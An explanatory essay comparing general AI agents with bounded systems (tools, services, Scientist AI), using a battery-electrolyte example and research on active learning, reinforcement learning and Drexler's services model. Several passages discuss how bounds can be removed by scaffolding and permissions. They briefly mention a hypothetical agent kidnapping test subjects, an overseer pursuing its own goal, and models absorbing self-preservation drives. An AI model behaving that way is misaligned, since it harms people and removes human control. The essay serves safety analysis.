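# Which AI capabilities require general agency, and how much value bounded systems could supply

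## What counts as a bounded system and what counts as a general agent

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Agency comes in degrees, from a thermostat, which has almost none, to a human project manager, who has a great deal. A general agent accepts goals in many domains and chooses its own steps and tools over a long task. A bounded system works on a task specified by people, who also fix in advance which actions it may take, what resources it may use and how long it may run. Within those limits it may act without asking anyone. Since at least 2011, people who worry about AI have argued over how much of the benefit of advanced AI depends on general agents and how much bounded systems could supply. Some of them want governments to restrict general agents, and how much benefit that policy would give up depends on the answer.

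A hypothetical company wants a better battery electrolyte, the medium that carries ions between the two electrodes. It can choose from four kinds of AI.

It could buy a property predictor, a model that estimates, say, how well a mixture conducts from its recipe. The chemist picks the recipes, reads the estimates and decides what to make. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, describes the same division of labour for drugs, where a model sorts chemical structures into useful and useless and doctors run the trials.

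A lab could buy an optimiser, a program that uses the results so far to pick the next mixture to test. If the lab connects it to a robot that mixes and measures, the system will run for a week with nobody approving each test. Engineers call this a closed loop because the results feed back into the next choice without a person in between. But the optimiser can only pick mixtures of the ingredients somebody loaded into the robot.

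It could give the chemist a chatbot that suggests additives, explains a failed test or drafts the patent application, but only in response to the chemist's messages.

Or it could give an agent a budget and the goal of finding a better electrolyte by next spring. The agent would search the literature, write analysis code, order chemicals and book time at a contract laboratory. In month three it might conclude that the electrode coating is the problem and start working on that instead.

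Only the last of these is a general agent. The other three are bounded, but for different reasons. People often rank AI systems on a single scale from weak to powerful, which hides those reasons.

### Competence, breadth and independence

Competence is how well a system does its tasks, breadth is how many kinds of task it can do, and independence is how much it does without a person's approval. The electrolyte predictor might make its one estimate better than any living chemist and still have no breadth or independence. The optimiser is independent but just as narrow. The chatbot has enormous breadth but acts only when a person prompts it.

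*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a physicist's case against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), defines AGI by these same properties, which it calls autonomy, generality and intelligence. It reserves "full" AGI for a system that has all three at or above the level of top human experts. No single person meets this standard, since nobody is a top expert at everything. A general agent doesn't have to meet it either. An assistant that accepts any task and works on its own, but does so clumsily, is a general agent and still far from AGI.

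Aguirre uses the scheme to decide which systems should carry strict liability, under which a developer answers for harm without anyone having to prove fault. He wants it for systems that combine all three properties at a high level. Ordinary fault-based liability would still apply to systems that are clearly weak, narrow or passive. A product's place in the scheme therefore affects its developer's liability, and four familiar products fall in rather different places.

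| System | Competence | Breadth | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model such as AlphaFold | Above any person at predicting structures | One kind of input, one kind of output | None: a biologist runs it and uses the result |
| Driverless car | Good enough for the road, in the places where it operates | Driving | High: nobody approves each turn |
| Chatbot | Professional level or better at many tasks | Very wide | Low: it answers and stops |
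| Coding agent | Expert level at much programming | Wide, within what a computer can do | Low to high, depending on its permissions |

AlphaFold is the clearest example of a bounded system. By Aguirre's figure, it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4, so superhuman competence at one thing does not always take a huge general model. Coding agents are harder to classify. In March 2025, Aguirre listed advanced coding assistants as examples of tool AI, well outside the dangerous intersection of the three properties. A year later, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) described coding agents that complete many steps from a single prompt and have a setting that skips permission requests. With that setting on, a coding agent has a fair amount of all three properties.

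Aguirre concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing one of these properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems with deliberately weakened planning ability, or building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do, but he doesn't claim that either approach works. Even a seemingly narrow task like driving can require breadth. He notes that fairly small systems drive fairly reliably, but the reliability that a safety-critical job demands takes extensive knowledge of the world, such as what a ball rolling into the road usually means.

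A system can act without approval and still have very little agency. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for what it calls functional agency: the system generates actions toward an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and changes its behaviour when that relation changes, so as to keep doing well. A thermostat acts without permission but meets only the first condition. A driverless car meets all three to some degree, since it models how steering and braking change its position and adapts to road conditions.

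One can test the conditions on the electrolyte systems by secretly swapping the contents of two of the robot's bottles. The optimiser will get some bad results and move to other mixtures, while the predictor will keep returning the same numbers.

Miehling and colleagues at IBM Research rate a language model below a driverless car on its grasp of outcomes, because they think the model holds only correlations between prompts and responses. Many researchers would dispute that. The rating also applies only to a model on its own, and the paper's larger argument is that a system built from models, tools and people can have more agency than any of its parts. Still, the comparison shows that a narrow system can have more agency than a broad one, since a car that can only drive acts on the world constantly, while a language model that can discuss anything may never act.

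They also separate autonomy over means from autonomy over ends. Functional agency covers only the choice of means toward a goal that someone else has set. General agents, as defined here, also need only that kind of autonomy. The electrolyte agent must be free to choose how it serves the company's purposes, but it doesn't need purposes of its own.

### Tools, agents and oracles

Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from a 2012 charity evaluation, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell, the organisation he then co-directed, would not recommend a group that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the group assumed such an AI would be an agent. He gave Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes it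 can change the settings and look at another. In his terms, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. He had tried the idea out a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and a supporter of the group. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) presents it as a few lines of pseudocode that predict and score the outcome of each possible action and end with the command "report". Tallinn brought in a classification from a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was then writing: oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Karnofsky regarded his tool as a kind of oracle. The oracles people usually discussed were agents locked in a box, but he argued that a tool has no wants to contain. Later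 contributions include Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Gwern's essay, Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI.

Karnofsky's version relies heavily on the assumptions that programmers can separate calculating from executing, which he thought true of most or all modern software, and that the data set D is fixed. He did allow a tool a short, pre-approved list of simple actions for gathering more data, and he imagined people extending that list one domain at a time as they gained confidence in it. The electrolyte optimiser is a borderline case because the only actions it executes are those that collect its own data, yet collecting data is the whole reason the company bought it.

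### Bounded by training, bounded by deployment

The electrolyte predictor is bounded by its training. It turns recipes into numbers and has no other output, so no instruction, permission or extra software will get it to order chemicals.

The chatbot, by contrast, runs on a general-purpose model, which developers trained to handle many kinds of task. It is bounded by its deployment, specifically by the ordinary program code around the model (the scaffold), which passes the chemist's question in and displays the answer. If a developer rewrote that code to run the answer as a command, feed the result back in and repeat, the same model would be most of the way to being the project agent.

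Tallinn anticipated this in 2011, when he asked Karnofsky whether it would be rather trivial to turn his reporting program into a genie or a sovereign by adding a main loop that uses the predictions to maximise some goal. Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", because he was unsure whether a program that could only send packets of data would accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied human. He had also said that hooking Google Maps up to drive a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", which now looks wrong.

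Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, gives the modern version of this point by dividing an agent's power to act into three components. Autonomy depends on how people configure the system, and the action space (the set of things it can do) depends on the tools they attach. Goal complexity, meaning how well the system pursues a high-level objective over a long period, depends on the underlying model and its memory. The first two are therefore decided at deployment. ChatGPT, for instance, can access a user's Google Drive only if the user turns on a tool for it or provides a browser or code tool along with the login details.

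Stein also measured how people use this freedom. He collected 177,436 publicly available tools written for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software, and sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something, such as editing a file or sending an email. The last group's share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are only a proxy for use, since nobody observed whether an agent ever called the tools, and 90% of the downloads were of software-related tools, so the figure mostly describes programmers. Still, it suggests that people readily loosen a bound when they can do so by changing settings.

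This is why estimates of the value of bounded systems can differ so much. If the category includes only systems bounded by their training, it covers protein structure prediction, weather forecasting, speech recognition, superhuman Go and the like. It becomes much broader if it also includes general-purpose models that people allow only to answer. Those models do the drafting, tutoring, translating, literature searching and code suggestion that people use chatbots for, which is a large part of what the public now means by AI. Under the stricter definition, the electrolyte company would keep its predictor and its optimiser but lose the model that explains failed tests.

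Aguirre defines tool AI broadly, as a combination of narrow models and general-purpose models of roughly human ability, under guaranteed human control. His claim that people could have almost everything they want from AI without AGI therefore covers a very large category of systems. A critic who takes "tool" to mean something like AlphaFold will find the claim absurd, though the two may agree on the facts.

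What counts as a bounded system also matters for policy. If a government bans the training of highly capable general-purpose models, it loses their ability to answer questions as well as their ability to act. Restricting only tools and permissions preserves the question answering, but leaves in place a model that a short loop of code could turn into an agent.

The term "tool AI" is also used inconsistently. Karnofsky's tool displays its results and stops, whereas Aguirre's category can include "competent but narrow and controllable agents". The term is clearer when reserved for AI that informs or assists people who make the decisions themselves. By this definition, the predictor and the chatbot are tool AI, and the optimiser is a bounded system but not a tool.

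### Four senses of "require"

People who say that some task requires general agency seldom say what they are comparing it with. The fair comparison sets a general agent against the best combination of bounded systems and human workers that anyone could put together for the same task, rather than against one tool used alone. Suppose that such a combination delivers a result of quality *q* after an elapsed time *t*, using *h* hours of human work, and that no result below some minimum quality is any use. The claim that the task requires general agency can then mean four things:

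1. The task is impossible without it. No combination of bounded systems and people reaches the minimum quality, however large *t* and *h* become.
2. The result is less accurate without it. With the same *t* and *h*, the combination reaches a lower *q* than the agent does.
3. The work is slower without it. The combination reaches the same *q* with the same *h*, but *t* is longer.
4. The work is costlier in human labour without it. The combination reaches the same *q* in the same *t*, but *h* is larger.

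The hardest claim to establish, by far, is that a task is impossible without a general AI agent. People are general agents, so a team of people with good tools can do anything that people already do. Chemists, for example, were finding new electrolytes long before they had AI. The claim could be true only for tasks that are too fast, too large or too difficult for people. Even then, a bounded system may be able to do the task. A driverless car, for example, brakes faster than its passenger could approve the braking.

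Either side can be more accurate. An agent that notices a bad result and changes its plan may end up with a better electrolyte than a chemist who follows a fixed protocol. But errors accumulate over a long task. Aguirre points out that if a job has 20 steps and all of them have to be right, each step must be about 97% reliable for the job to succeed even half the time (0.97 to the twentieth power is 0.54). A chemist who checks the work at step ten can catch some of the errors before the agent builds on them.

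Speed is an argument for general agency only when the delays come from work that nobody could specify in advance. If the robot needs an hour for each test and a chemist approves the next mixture once a day, two hundred tests take 200 days. Without the approvals, they take a little over eight days. The optimiser can deliver all of that saving without any breadth, because the delay came from waiting for a person and a bounded system can work independently.

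The same test applies to human labour, where the general agent has a more natural advantage. After the predictor and the optimiser have run, the chemist still has to chase a supplier, convert a data file and work out why Tuesday's readings drifted. A bounded system could probably do each of these jobs, but someone has to foresee the job, build or configure the system and connect it to the rest, and those hours also count towards *h*. The company can also trade the quantities against each other, for example by hiring a second chemist, which raises *h* and lowers *t*. A claim that agents halve the time therefore means little without knowing how quality and human labour changed.

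## Whether finding things out requires choosing actions

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that buyers prefer a finished job to good advice, which favors agents. More surprisingly, he also argues that agents will be better at working things out. If he is right, even a company that only wants information has a use for an agent, because it will get worse answers from an AI that isn't allowed to choose actions, even if it hires people to act on those answers.

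### The superset argument

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool. An agent can do anything a tool can do, because it can decline to take any action except reporting its answer. The set of possible agents therefore includes everything the set of possible tools does, and more. An agent does better than a tool wherever acting helps, and otherwise matches it.

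He attaches two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where actions are useless. Where actions are useful, it needs a long enough horizon for the later gains to exceed the losses from exploring. Both conditions can fail in practice. A laboratory that can run only thirty tests may do better with a plain predictor trained on published results than with an agent that uses twenty of the tests to learn which tests are worth running.

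He also concedes that "at least as good" allows a tie, so a reader could accept the proof and still think that tools and agents are equally intelligent. He adds that systems with more choices built in are harder to implement, can take far more computation to train, and may need either more data or less. He still expects agents to outperform tools as hardware improves and problems get harder.

To show that the advantage is real, he lists the choices a learning system can make. While computing an answer, a neural network can choose which parts of the input to focus on (called attention), how long to keep computing and what to look up in an external memory. During training, it can choose which examples to study next and how much to adjust itself after each one. It can request new data where its predictions are least certain. Another program can choose the network's design, such as the number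 of layers. A system can also run experiments in the world and learn from the results.

Most of these choices still produce a tool, as in AlphaFold, which relies heavily on attention. If a program tunes the layers of the electrolyte predictor, the chemist gets a better predictor. Gwern counts all of these choices as actions. He shows that choice is useful almost everywhere in machine learning, but he also stretches "agency" to cover systems that nobody in this debate wanted to restrict. Gathering data and running experiments are the more serious cases because the system has to affect something outside itself, even if it only asks a person for a label.

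### Ten tests or a thousand

Gwern thinks choosing data helps so much because most data points contain little news. A simple case shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose a salt dissolves in the electrolyte solvent up to some concentration and clouds it above that. The chemist wants to know that limit to within 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each test comes out either clear or cloudy.

If the concentrations are random, only the nearest test on each side of the limit matters. With *n* random tests, those two will typically be about 1/*n* from the limit, so the chemist needs about 1,000 tests.

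A program that chooses its own tests starts at 0.5. If the liquid is clear, the limit is higher, so the program tries 0.75 next; if it is cloudy, the program tries 0.25. Each test halves the remaining interval, so ten tests shrink it by a factor of 1,024, enough to find the limit to within a thousandth. The advantage over random testing grows as the chemist asks for more precision. Finding the limit to within a millionth takes about twenty chosen tests or a million random ones.

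Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, starts from the same kind of example and shows how easily the advantage disappears. In active learning, the learner chooses which data points to have labelled. If the electrolyte works only inside a window of concentrations 0.001 wide, a failure at 0.5 doesn't show whether the window is higher or lower. Each failed test rules out only about one slot in a thousand, so however the program chooses its tests, it needs around 500 for an even chance of finding the window.

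A wider window makes the problem easy again. If the window covers a fifth of the range, it should take about five random tests to hit, and bisection can then find the two edges with about twenty more. So the same method might need 25 tests or 1,000, and the chemist can't tell which without knowing roughly how wide the window is.

Real tests also give wrong readings. One false result at 0.5 permanently sends plain bisection into the wrong half. In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, Hanneke (2025) proved that choosing which examples to label still helps for every class of rules when no rule in the class fits the labels perfectly. The saving is much smaller than in the clean case, though. The main term in the number of labels is multiplied by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best available rule, so the learner saves less when the data are messier.

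The range of permitted queries matters too. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares a learner that must pick examples from a given pool with one that can construct any example. Both must find a straight line that separates two kinds of point in a plane. To reach an error rate of *ε*, the first learner needs on the order of 1/*ε* labels in the worst case, while the second needs only on the order of log(1/*ε*). Being able to construct examples makes no such difference with the narrow window.

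The straight-line result supports Gwern, since a wider choice of actions made a slow problem fast to solve. But the choice was only modestly wider, which corresponds to letting the robot blend any mixture instead of picking from the bottles on the shelf.

### Adaptive systems can still be bounded

Bisection is adaptive, because each test depends on the results so far, but it is also tightly bounded. The chemist fixed the goal (find the limit), the one kind of action (test a concentration) and the point at which to stop. The program can't order a different salt or assess whether solubility matters. A bounded system can therefore achieve the full reduction from a thousand tests to ten, and the same is true of the reduction achieved by the electrolyte optimiser in the previous section.

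Much of Gwern's other evidence is similar. He cites medical trials that stop early once the results are clear, algorithms that assign more trials to the most promising or most uncertain options, and automatic searches for good neural network settings. In all of these, people specify the available actions and how results are scored.

His most striking case is AlphaGo, the Go program. Training it to predict the moves in human games brought it to professional strength, and playing against itself then made it superhuman. He explains that imitation wasn't enough because good players avoid terrible moves, so the records contain almost no examples of how to answer them. A program trained only on the records can therefore fail badly when an opponent plays one. Self-play supplies the missing examples. But even during self-play, AlphaGo had one goal, winning, and one kind of action, placing a stone.

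AlphaGo counts against the version of tool AI in which a program calculates the best answer from a fixed data set. It is much weaker evidence that AI must accept goals in many domains or choose its own tools. Showing that adaptivity helps does not show that general agency helps, and the superset argument doesn't distinguish the two.

### Choosing the question

The best reply is that research involves many choices for which nobody has listed the options. Somebody has to decide which property to measure, which instrument to build and when to give up on an idea. The project agent made such a choice when it concluded that the electrode coating was the real problem. The bisection program could find the salt's limit to nine decimal places, but that result would not show that the limit was irrelevant.

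Nick Bostrom makes a broader version of the point in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Gwern quotes. He thinks special-purpose software could never cover all the tasks in a modern economy, and many of the tasks would change before anyone finished writing the software for them. He sees a great advantage in software that can learn new tasks by itself and discover which new tasks need doing.

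To make these choices by a fixed rule, a laboratory could treat its lines of research as competing options and move money towards whichever is producing results, but someone would still have to list the options and score partial progress. The list would omit any instrument that nobody has thought of, and progress is hard to score because a project about to succeed can look exactly like a dead end for months. A program that followed a rule broad enough to propose any question and any instrument would already be close to a general agent.

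The reply is right that these choices are hard to automate with narrow programs, but people can make them, so an AI agent doesn't have to. The chemist may decide whether to abandon a salt only three or four times a year, so handing those decisions to an AI gains very little unless it makes them better.

It might well make them better. A system that has read the entire literature could identify the coating as a possible cause in the first week. But a chatbot could do the same and tell the chemist. The case for general agency is strongest where open-ended choices come so fast, or depend on so much detail, that a person can't keep up. Someone tracking a fault through a large program, for example, may have to decide what to look at next every few minutes.

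Bostrom also raised the possibility that agency will appear inside the tool. A program that searches for answers to very hard questions may have to plan its search, including what data to gather and how to use its computing resources, which begins to make it look like an agent. Bostrom meant this as a safety warning, but Gwern uses it to argue that a sufficiently capable tool will need to be creative in planning its search. That may be true, but neither shows how capable a tool can become before it needs this, and AlphaFold outperformed every human expert at its task without planning any research.

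### What a competent agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. This is easy to misread as the converse, that any system containing such a model must be an agent.

The assumptions are fairly strict. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent sees the current state completely, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each result with a fixed probability *P*. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent is competent, meaning that for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best chance any agent could have. The assumptions don't cover how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

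The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Imagine a robot that has to press an unreliable button 100 times. It can bet that the button will work at most 30 times, or that it will work more than 30 times, and its first move commits it to one of the bets. A competent robot will choose the likelier one. By changing the number 30 until the robot switches, an observer can estimate the probability that the button works. Repeating this for every state and action gives a table of what leads to what. The error in each entry is at most

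√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

Longer tasks require an agent to have a more accurate model of its environment. If an agent's chance of success is at least 90% of the best possible on goals with 101 steps, its model's estimate of the probability of a result that happens half the time is off by at most about 0.075. With 1,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.024. But Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain any model, even if it performs perfectly.

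They also tried the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violates the competence assumption, but the recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything, which the original proof did not cover, and to less general agents that only need to handle choices between two alternatives.

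The theorem shows that competence requires knowledge. It doesn't prove the converse, that a system which predicts well must have goals or must have learned by pursuing them. The model recovered in the proof is a table of probabilities, which can be perfectly accurate without belonging to any agent. The agents in the experiments learned from records of random actions, so collecting the data didn't require choosing actions with a purpose. The theorem is therefore compatible with proposals such as the predictor in Bengio's Scientist AI, which would model the world without acting in it.

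Two other consequences make bounded systems harder to defend. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough to work out good actions for any well-defined objective, with no further data. Anyone who has such a model needs only a planning program to turn it into a competent agent. They also note that in some domains nobody can learn the dynamics well enough in advance. An agent there has to learn as it acts, no faster than the world responds, so Gwern's argument still mostly holds in those domains.

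### Training on outcomes

The strongest evidence for Gwern's view came after he wrote the essay. Since 2024, developers have sold reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its choices. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely. Gwern had described treating a model's outputs as actions that eventually earn a reward. Here the actions are the tokens, or pieces of words, that the model writes.

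The improvement can be large. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way without first giving it worked examples. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company's finished model scored 79.8%, compared with 39.2% for V3, its earlier general-purpose model. None of this requires the product to act, since a user can type in a problem and simply read the answer.

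Researchers disagree about what the training adds. If it taught new methods, the trained model should solve problems that the original can't solve in any number of attempts. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the original model solved more problems when each model had hundreds of attempts per problem. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from, giving each eight attempts per problem in physics and mathematics. Under tight limits on length, 82% of the change in scores came from whether the model finished within the limit. With looser limits, the main change was that the trained models gave right answers more reliably. Problems that the original models had never solved added at most 2.1 percentage points to the scores.

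That last figure probably understates how much reinforcement learning contributed in total. All of Yang's starting models could already reason at length, and several had learned to do so by imitating DeepSeek's R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided this problem by starting from a small model with no such training. Reinforcement learning raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the best next token. These substitutions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" was enough to recover 35%. The original model could evidently already write most of a good solution, and the training improved a small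 number of decisions about how to continue.

Other researchers think the training can do more. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that by perfecting small sub-tasks, the training lets the model build chains of reasoning it could not produce before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the disappointing results to the usual method, in which a problem the model never solves never produces a reward, and claims that ordering the problems better can extend what the model can solve. The question is still open, especially for the largest models, because Yang's biggest model had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

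The answer has limited bearing on the value of bounded systems, because a user who gets the right answer on the first attempt has gained a lot, even if the old model would have found it within two hundred attempts. Gwern was right that training on outcomes produces better answers than prediction alone. But the model in these experiments was still trained toward one goal, a correct final answer, its only kind of action was writing the next token, and people had fixed the test in advance. A government that banned reinforcement learning to prevent agents would also remove much of the mathematical ability of systems that only answer questions.

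## Building general capability from separate bounded parts

AlphaFold predicts protein structures very well, but it can't run a drug company. If bounded systems are to supply most of the value of advanced AI, people will have to combine them. Eric Drexler proposed a way to do this, called Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He was arguing against a common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that keeps improving itself.

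*AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results on some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's model example is translation, a task that ends once the system has translated the text it was given. Knowing chemistry, history and psychology improves the system's translations without giving it any other task, so a service can have very broad knowledge and still have a narrow task.

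The services handle a broad range of tasks only as a collection. Some coordinate others, and some develop a new service when a customer wants something that no existing service provides. Agents are one product among many, so a customer who needs a driverless car can have one. But Drexler thought a general agent would add little, because a collection that can build a service for any task can already do whatever the agent would do.

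### One project, service by service

Drexler worked through the example of engineering design. Suppose the battery company follows his scheme to design a battery pack for a delivery van.

An engineer describes the van to a conversational service in words and sketches. The service asks questions, such as whether the van will spend winter nights outdoors, and writes an informal description. Another service turns this into a specification, with figures for capacity, weight, cost and operating temperature, and the engineer corrects it.

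A design loop then starts, in which one program generates a candidate pack, another simulates it, and a third scores it against the specification and against unstated requirements, such as not catching fire in a crash. The loop might run thousands of times, storing useful partial designs in a library for later projects.

The best candidates are screened and compared with rival designs, and the company picks one to build. Once the vans are on the road, the developers use the vans' records to improve the next version of the design services, but the version in use doesn't change itself.

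Drexler points out that human engineers already divide design work in much this way, and that a single general agent would have to do the same jobs internally, even if those jobs were hidden from view.

Drexler is right about the individual jobs, but connecting them is harder. Suppose the simulations show that the winter range requires an extra 200 kg of cells, but the customer could get the same result by heating the depot. The simulator only predicts range, and the scorer only compares the prediction with the specification. In Drexler's scheme, the engineer has to notice that the specification sets the wrong requirement. Drexler doesn't count that as a delay, since finding out what people want is part of the design job.

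Drexler treats medical research similarly. Other writers had imagined an agent that is told to cure cancer and kidnaps test subjects. Drexler replied that research consists of many different jobs, and that law and ethics already require human oversight of animal experiments and clinical treatment. He found it hard to imagine developers treating all of medical research as one task for a generic system to learn. That is much easier to imagine now that developers train one model on a large share of the published literature and then give it tools.

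### The cost of joining the parts

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo broadly agreed with Drexler that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. For example, a service might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers without understanding the law as they do. But Ngo thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

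Some tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. Ngo's example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. If one service did the understanding and another wrote the essay, it is unclear what the first would pass to the second. The van project avoids this problem because engineers have specifications, which contain most of what one stage needs from the previous one, whereas nobody has an equivalent document for an impression. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a blog post about Drexler's report, treats Drexler's case as an argument about how lumpy tasks are, meaning how much they consist of large pieces that people can't divide.

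Ngo also pointed out that end-to-end training, in which one network learns the whole path from input to output, was already beating systems with human-designed connections on fairly simple tasks. He accepted that a good system might have parts, but expected people to fall behind if they insisted on understanding what each part did and what passed between them. Drexler considered end-to-end training compatible with services, because a developer can train each service that way and still confine it to one job.

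The remaining objection to building separate services is that it wastes effort by training the same abilities many times. People use the same memory, language and reasoning for nearly everything they do, so Ngo expected developers to merge services that needed similar abilities. He was largely right. One language model now translates, summarises, tutors and writes code, whereas Drexler had expected the components of a design system to be quite specialised. Ngo was less accurate in thinking that general AI would probably resemble people, who learned by acting fairly freely in the world. Language models learned a great deal from text before they acted on anything.

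Splitting up a task also takes work. According to *The Ann Arbor Architecture* (2025), most platforms for building AI agents, including Google's and Microsoft's, require the user to start with a specific task, usually a repetitive one, and split it into sub-tasks easy enough for a language model. If the splitting takes 40 hours and saves two hours each time the task comes up, the user breaks even after 20 repetitions. A company that designs a new battery pack every three years would need about 60 years to break even.

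This work produces a workflow, a sequence of model calls whose order people fix in advance. When Drexler and Ngo were writing, no general-purpose model was good enough for a fair comparison between workflows and agents. By 2024, such a comparison was possible in software repair. A system called Agentless had a model locate the fault and write several patches, then used tests to help choose between them. On a standard collection of bugs, it did at least as well as the open-source agents of the time, at low cost. Software repair suits a workflow unusually well, since the stages are familiar and a program can test the result. Models have also improved so much since 2024 that the result is weak evidence about today's agents.

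Something also has to assign work to the services. Ngo expected that to be an overseer service, trained to combine the others for any task that came up. The overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to run long enough to monitor long plans. If it had a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Developers could build the overseer out of bounded services too, but they would have to show that its job can be split into bounded parts.

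Ngo also expected competition to push people out. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice has no reason to stay, and the owners might then tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous. But Drexler argued in his report that senior people would keep the strategic decisions, because these are rarely urgent and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. His argument doesn't cover the thousands of small assignments that an overseer would make every day.

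### Services after language models

Drexler later restated his proposal in terms of language models. In what he calls an open agency, generative models produce varied proposals, varied critics help choose between them, and varied agents carry out the chosen actions. His essay *Role Architectures* explains how language models can play these roles in short, self-contained tasks. For example, a scaffold could call a model to propose a battery pack, then call the same model with different instructions to find faults in the proposal.

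This version no longer needs a separate specialised model for every job, which addresses much of Ngo's complaint about waste. But the bounds now come from how the model is deployed, so anyone who controls the scaffold can remove them.

Drexler contrasted the open-ended goals of agents with the time and budget limits of agencies. A reader commenting on *The open agency model* asked what would stop people from putting the same limits on a single agent, and nothing would. The electrolyte agent in the first section had a budget and a deadline, so it arguably meets LessWrong's definition of a service. It still isn't a bounded system, because nobody fixed which actions it could take.

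Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services and not as one independent agent. Clark (2026) did so in a newsletter issue called *My agents are working. Are yours?*

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Whereas Drexler divides AI by task, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would separate knowing from acting. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They want it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

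They claim that designing good experiments doesn't require human-like agency, because predictions are enough. Suppose the battery company has two theories of why its cells fail: the salt is at fault, or the electrode coating is. If a cell has an 80% chance of failing a test under both theories, the test can't distinguish them. In a better test, the chance of failure is 90% under the coating theory and 10% under the salt theory. If the theories start out equally likely and the cell fails, the coating theory becomes 90% likely. A short program can use such predictions to pick the most informative test from a list, though somebody still has to write the list.

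Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, described the design more exactly. Several of them work at LawZero, Bengio's non-profit laboratory. Their system has three stages:

1. **Preparing the data.** A program rewrites each source as a statement about the world. If a supplier's website says an additive is harmless, the data will record that the supplier made this claim on a certain date. Only measurements, completed computations and proofs go in as facts. The system then has to estimate whether the additive really is harmless.
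2. **Predicting.** The Predictor takes a question *y* and a context *x* and returns a probability, *Q*(*y* | *x*). It aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. On harder questions, a component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, rather like the steps of a proof sketch, and the system averages over them.
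3. **Releasing the answer.** Ordinary scaffold code decides whether to release the answer, and can first ask the Predictor how likely the release is to cause harm.

Ordinary language models learn to write what people write, and in doing so may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. The first stage addresses this problem with the Predictor, which is supposed to treat a threat or a lie as evidence about whoever wrote it.

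Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never favours one version of the Predictor over another because of the effects of its answers. The battery company couldn't choose a version because it led to the most sales. It could include the sales in the training data for a later version, but only as facts to explain.

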